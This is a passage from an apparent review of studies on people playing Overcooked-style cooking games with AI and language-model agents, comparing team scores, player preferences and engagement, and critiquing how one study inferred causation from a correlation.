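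Such comparisons often leave out language models because the models are too slow for live play. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* tested its agents with 20 volunteers in 2026 but left out ProAgent, which calls a language model for every action, because the delay was too long. Biswas and colleagues also had people play with their trained agents, and participants reported less workload and more team success with the agent that learned from adaptive partners. None of the participants had a language model as a teammate. The evidence about people and language-model teammates therefore comes largely from models that were old by late 2026.

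### Would the agents do as well without the person?

None of these studies directly compares mixed teams with the same agents playing without the person. A designer could make that comparison by removing the person, which leaves fewer cooks, or by replacing the person with another agent.

On the Partition map, neither player can complete an order alone, so either one would score zero without the other. People playing with the Hierarchical Language Agent scored 100 points there.

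DPT-Agent's fixed rules scored 65 points as the only cook in the ring-shaped kitchen, and students playing with the complete agent scored 112 there. The agent did 62% of the work in those games. As a rough estimate, if points are proportional to work, its share was about 69 points, close to what the rules earned alone. That would mean the student and the agent did not make each other much more productive.

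The Mutual Theory of Mind study allows a rough comparison between a person and a second agent as teammates. Two agents, one of them with a partner model, averaged 136 points in the same kitchen. People playing with the same kind of agent averaged 181 without messages and 165 with two-way messages, but those scores are higher partly because they are the best of three games. Given the variation that Zhang and colleagues report for the two agents, the agents' best of three games would average about 158. So a person seems to have been a somewhat better teammate than a second agent, and most of that advantage disappeared when both sides could send messages.

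Nobody has made even a rough comparison for a person with three agents, the case where one matters most. On MindAgent's level 3, two GPT-4 agents completed every order when orders came slowly. A person who joined three agents at that pace could hardly have improved the result and would have had little left to do. This may be why some of the 12 players felt sidelined.

### Enjoying the game and staying involved

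People don't always prefer the agent that scores highest. In the adaptive communication study, participants rated the agent as steadily more trustworthy and intelligent the more it talked, but their preferences didn't follow the same pattern. On the easy map, the inactive agent had the lowest scores, yet more than half the participants liked it best. In another comparison, the superactive agent scored nearly twice as much as the passive one, but 56% of participants preferred the passive agent and nobody chose the superactive one.

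Liu and colleagues explain this with flow theory, the idea in psychology that people are most absorbed when a task is about as difficult as they can manage, so players would welcome help when the kitchen is too hard and find it annoying otherwise. As evidence, they report a correlation of 0.93 between players' engagement and satisfaction (p = 0.00275), and conclude that engagement causes satisfaction. But a good score might increase both, so the correlation isn't enough to show causation. The p-value also fits seven data points, so they probably correlated the averages for the seven possible engagement ratings. Averaging hides how much individual players differed, and the correlation across all 192 games would almost certainly be weaker.

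How researchers select their data can also hide players' loss of interest. The Mutual Theory of Mind study excluded people who took part passively. This is reasonable for comparing agents, but a player who gives up because the agent does everything would also look passive.

Newer questionnaires ask about involvement more directly. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* asks players whether the agent got in their way, whether its behaviour was frustrating and whether the game was fun. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), which tested trained agents in teams of two and three, asks whether the work was well balanced. In its three-player games, each person played with another human and an agent, and rated both.

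Game records can show how involved players are without a questionnaire. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people played several games of Overcooked with an agent that could do most of the work itself. The team's score hardly improved, but people delivered a growing share of the dishes as they learned the game. Gong and colleagues saved every action in their 2023 games, so the same measure could show how much work was left for the players when they cooked with three agents.
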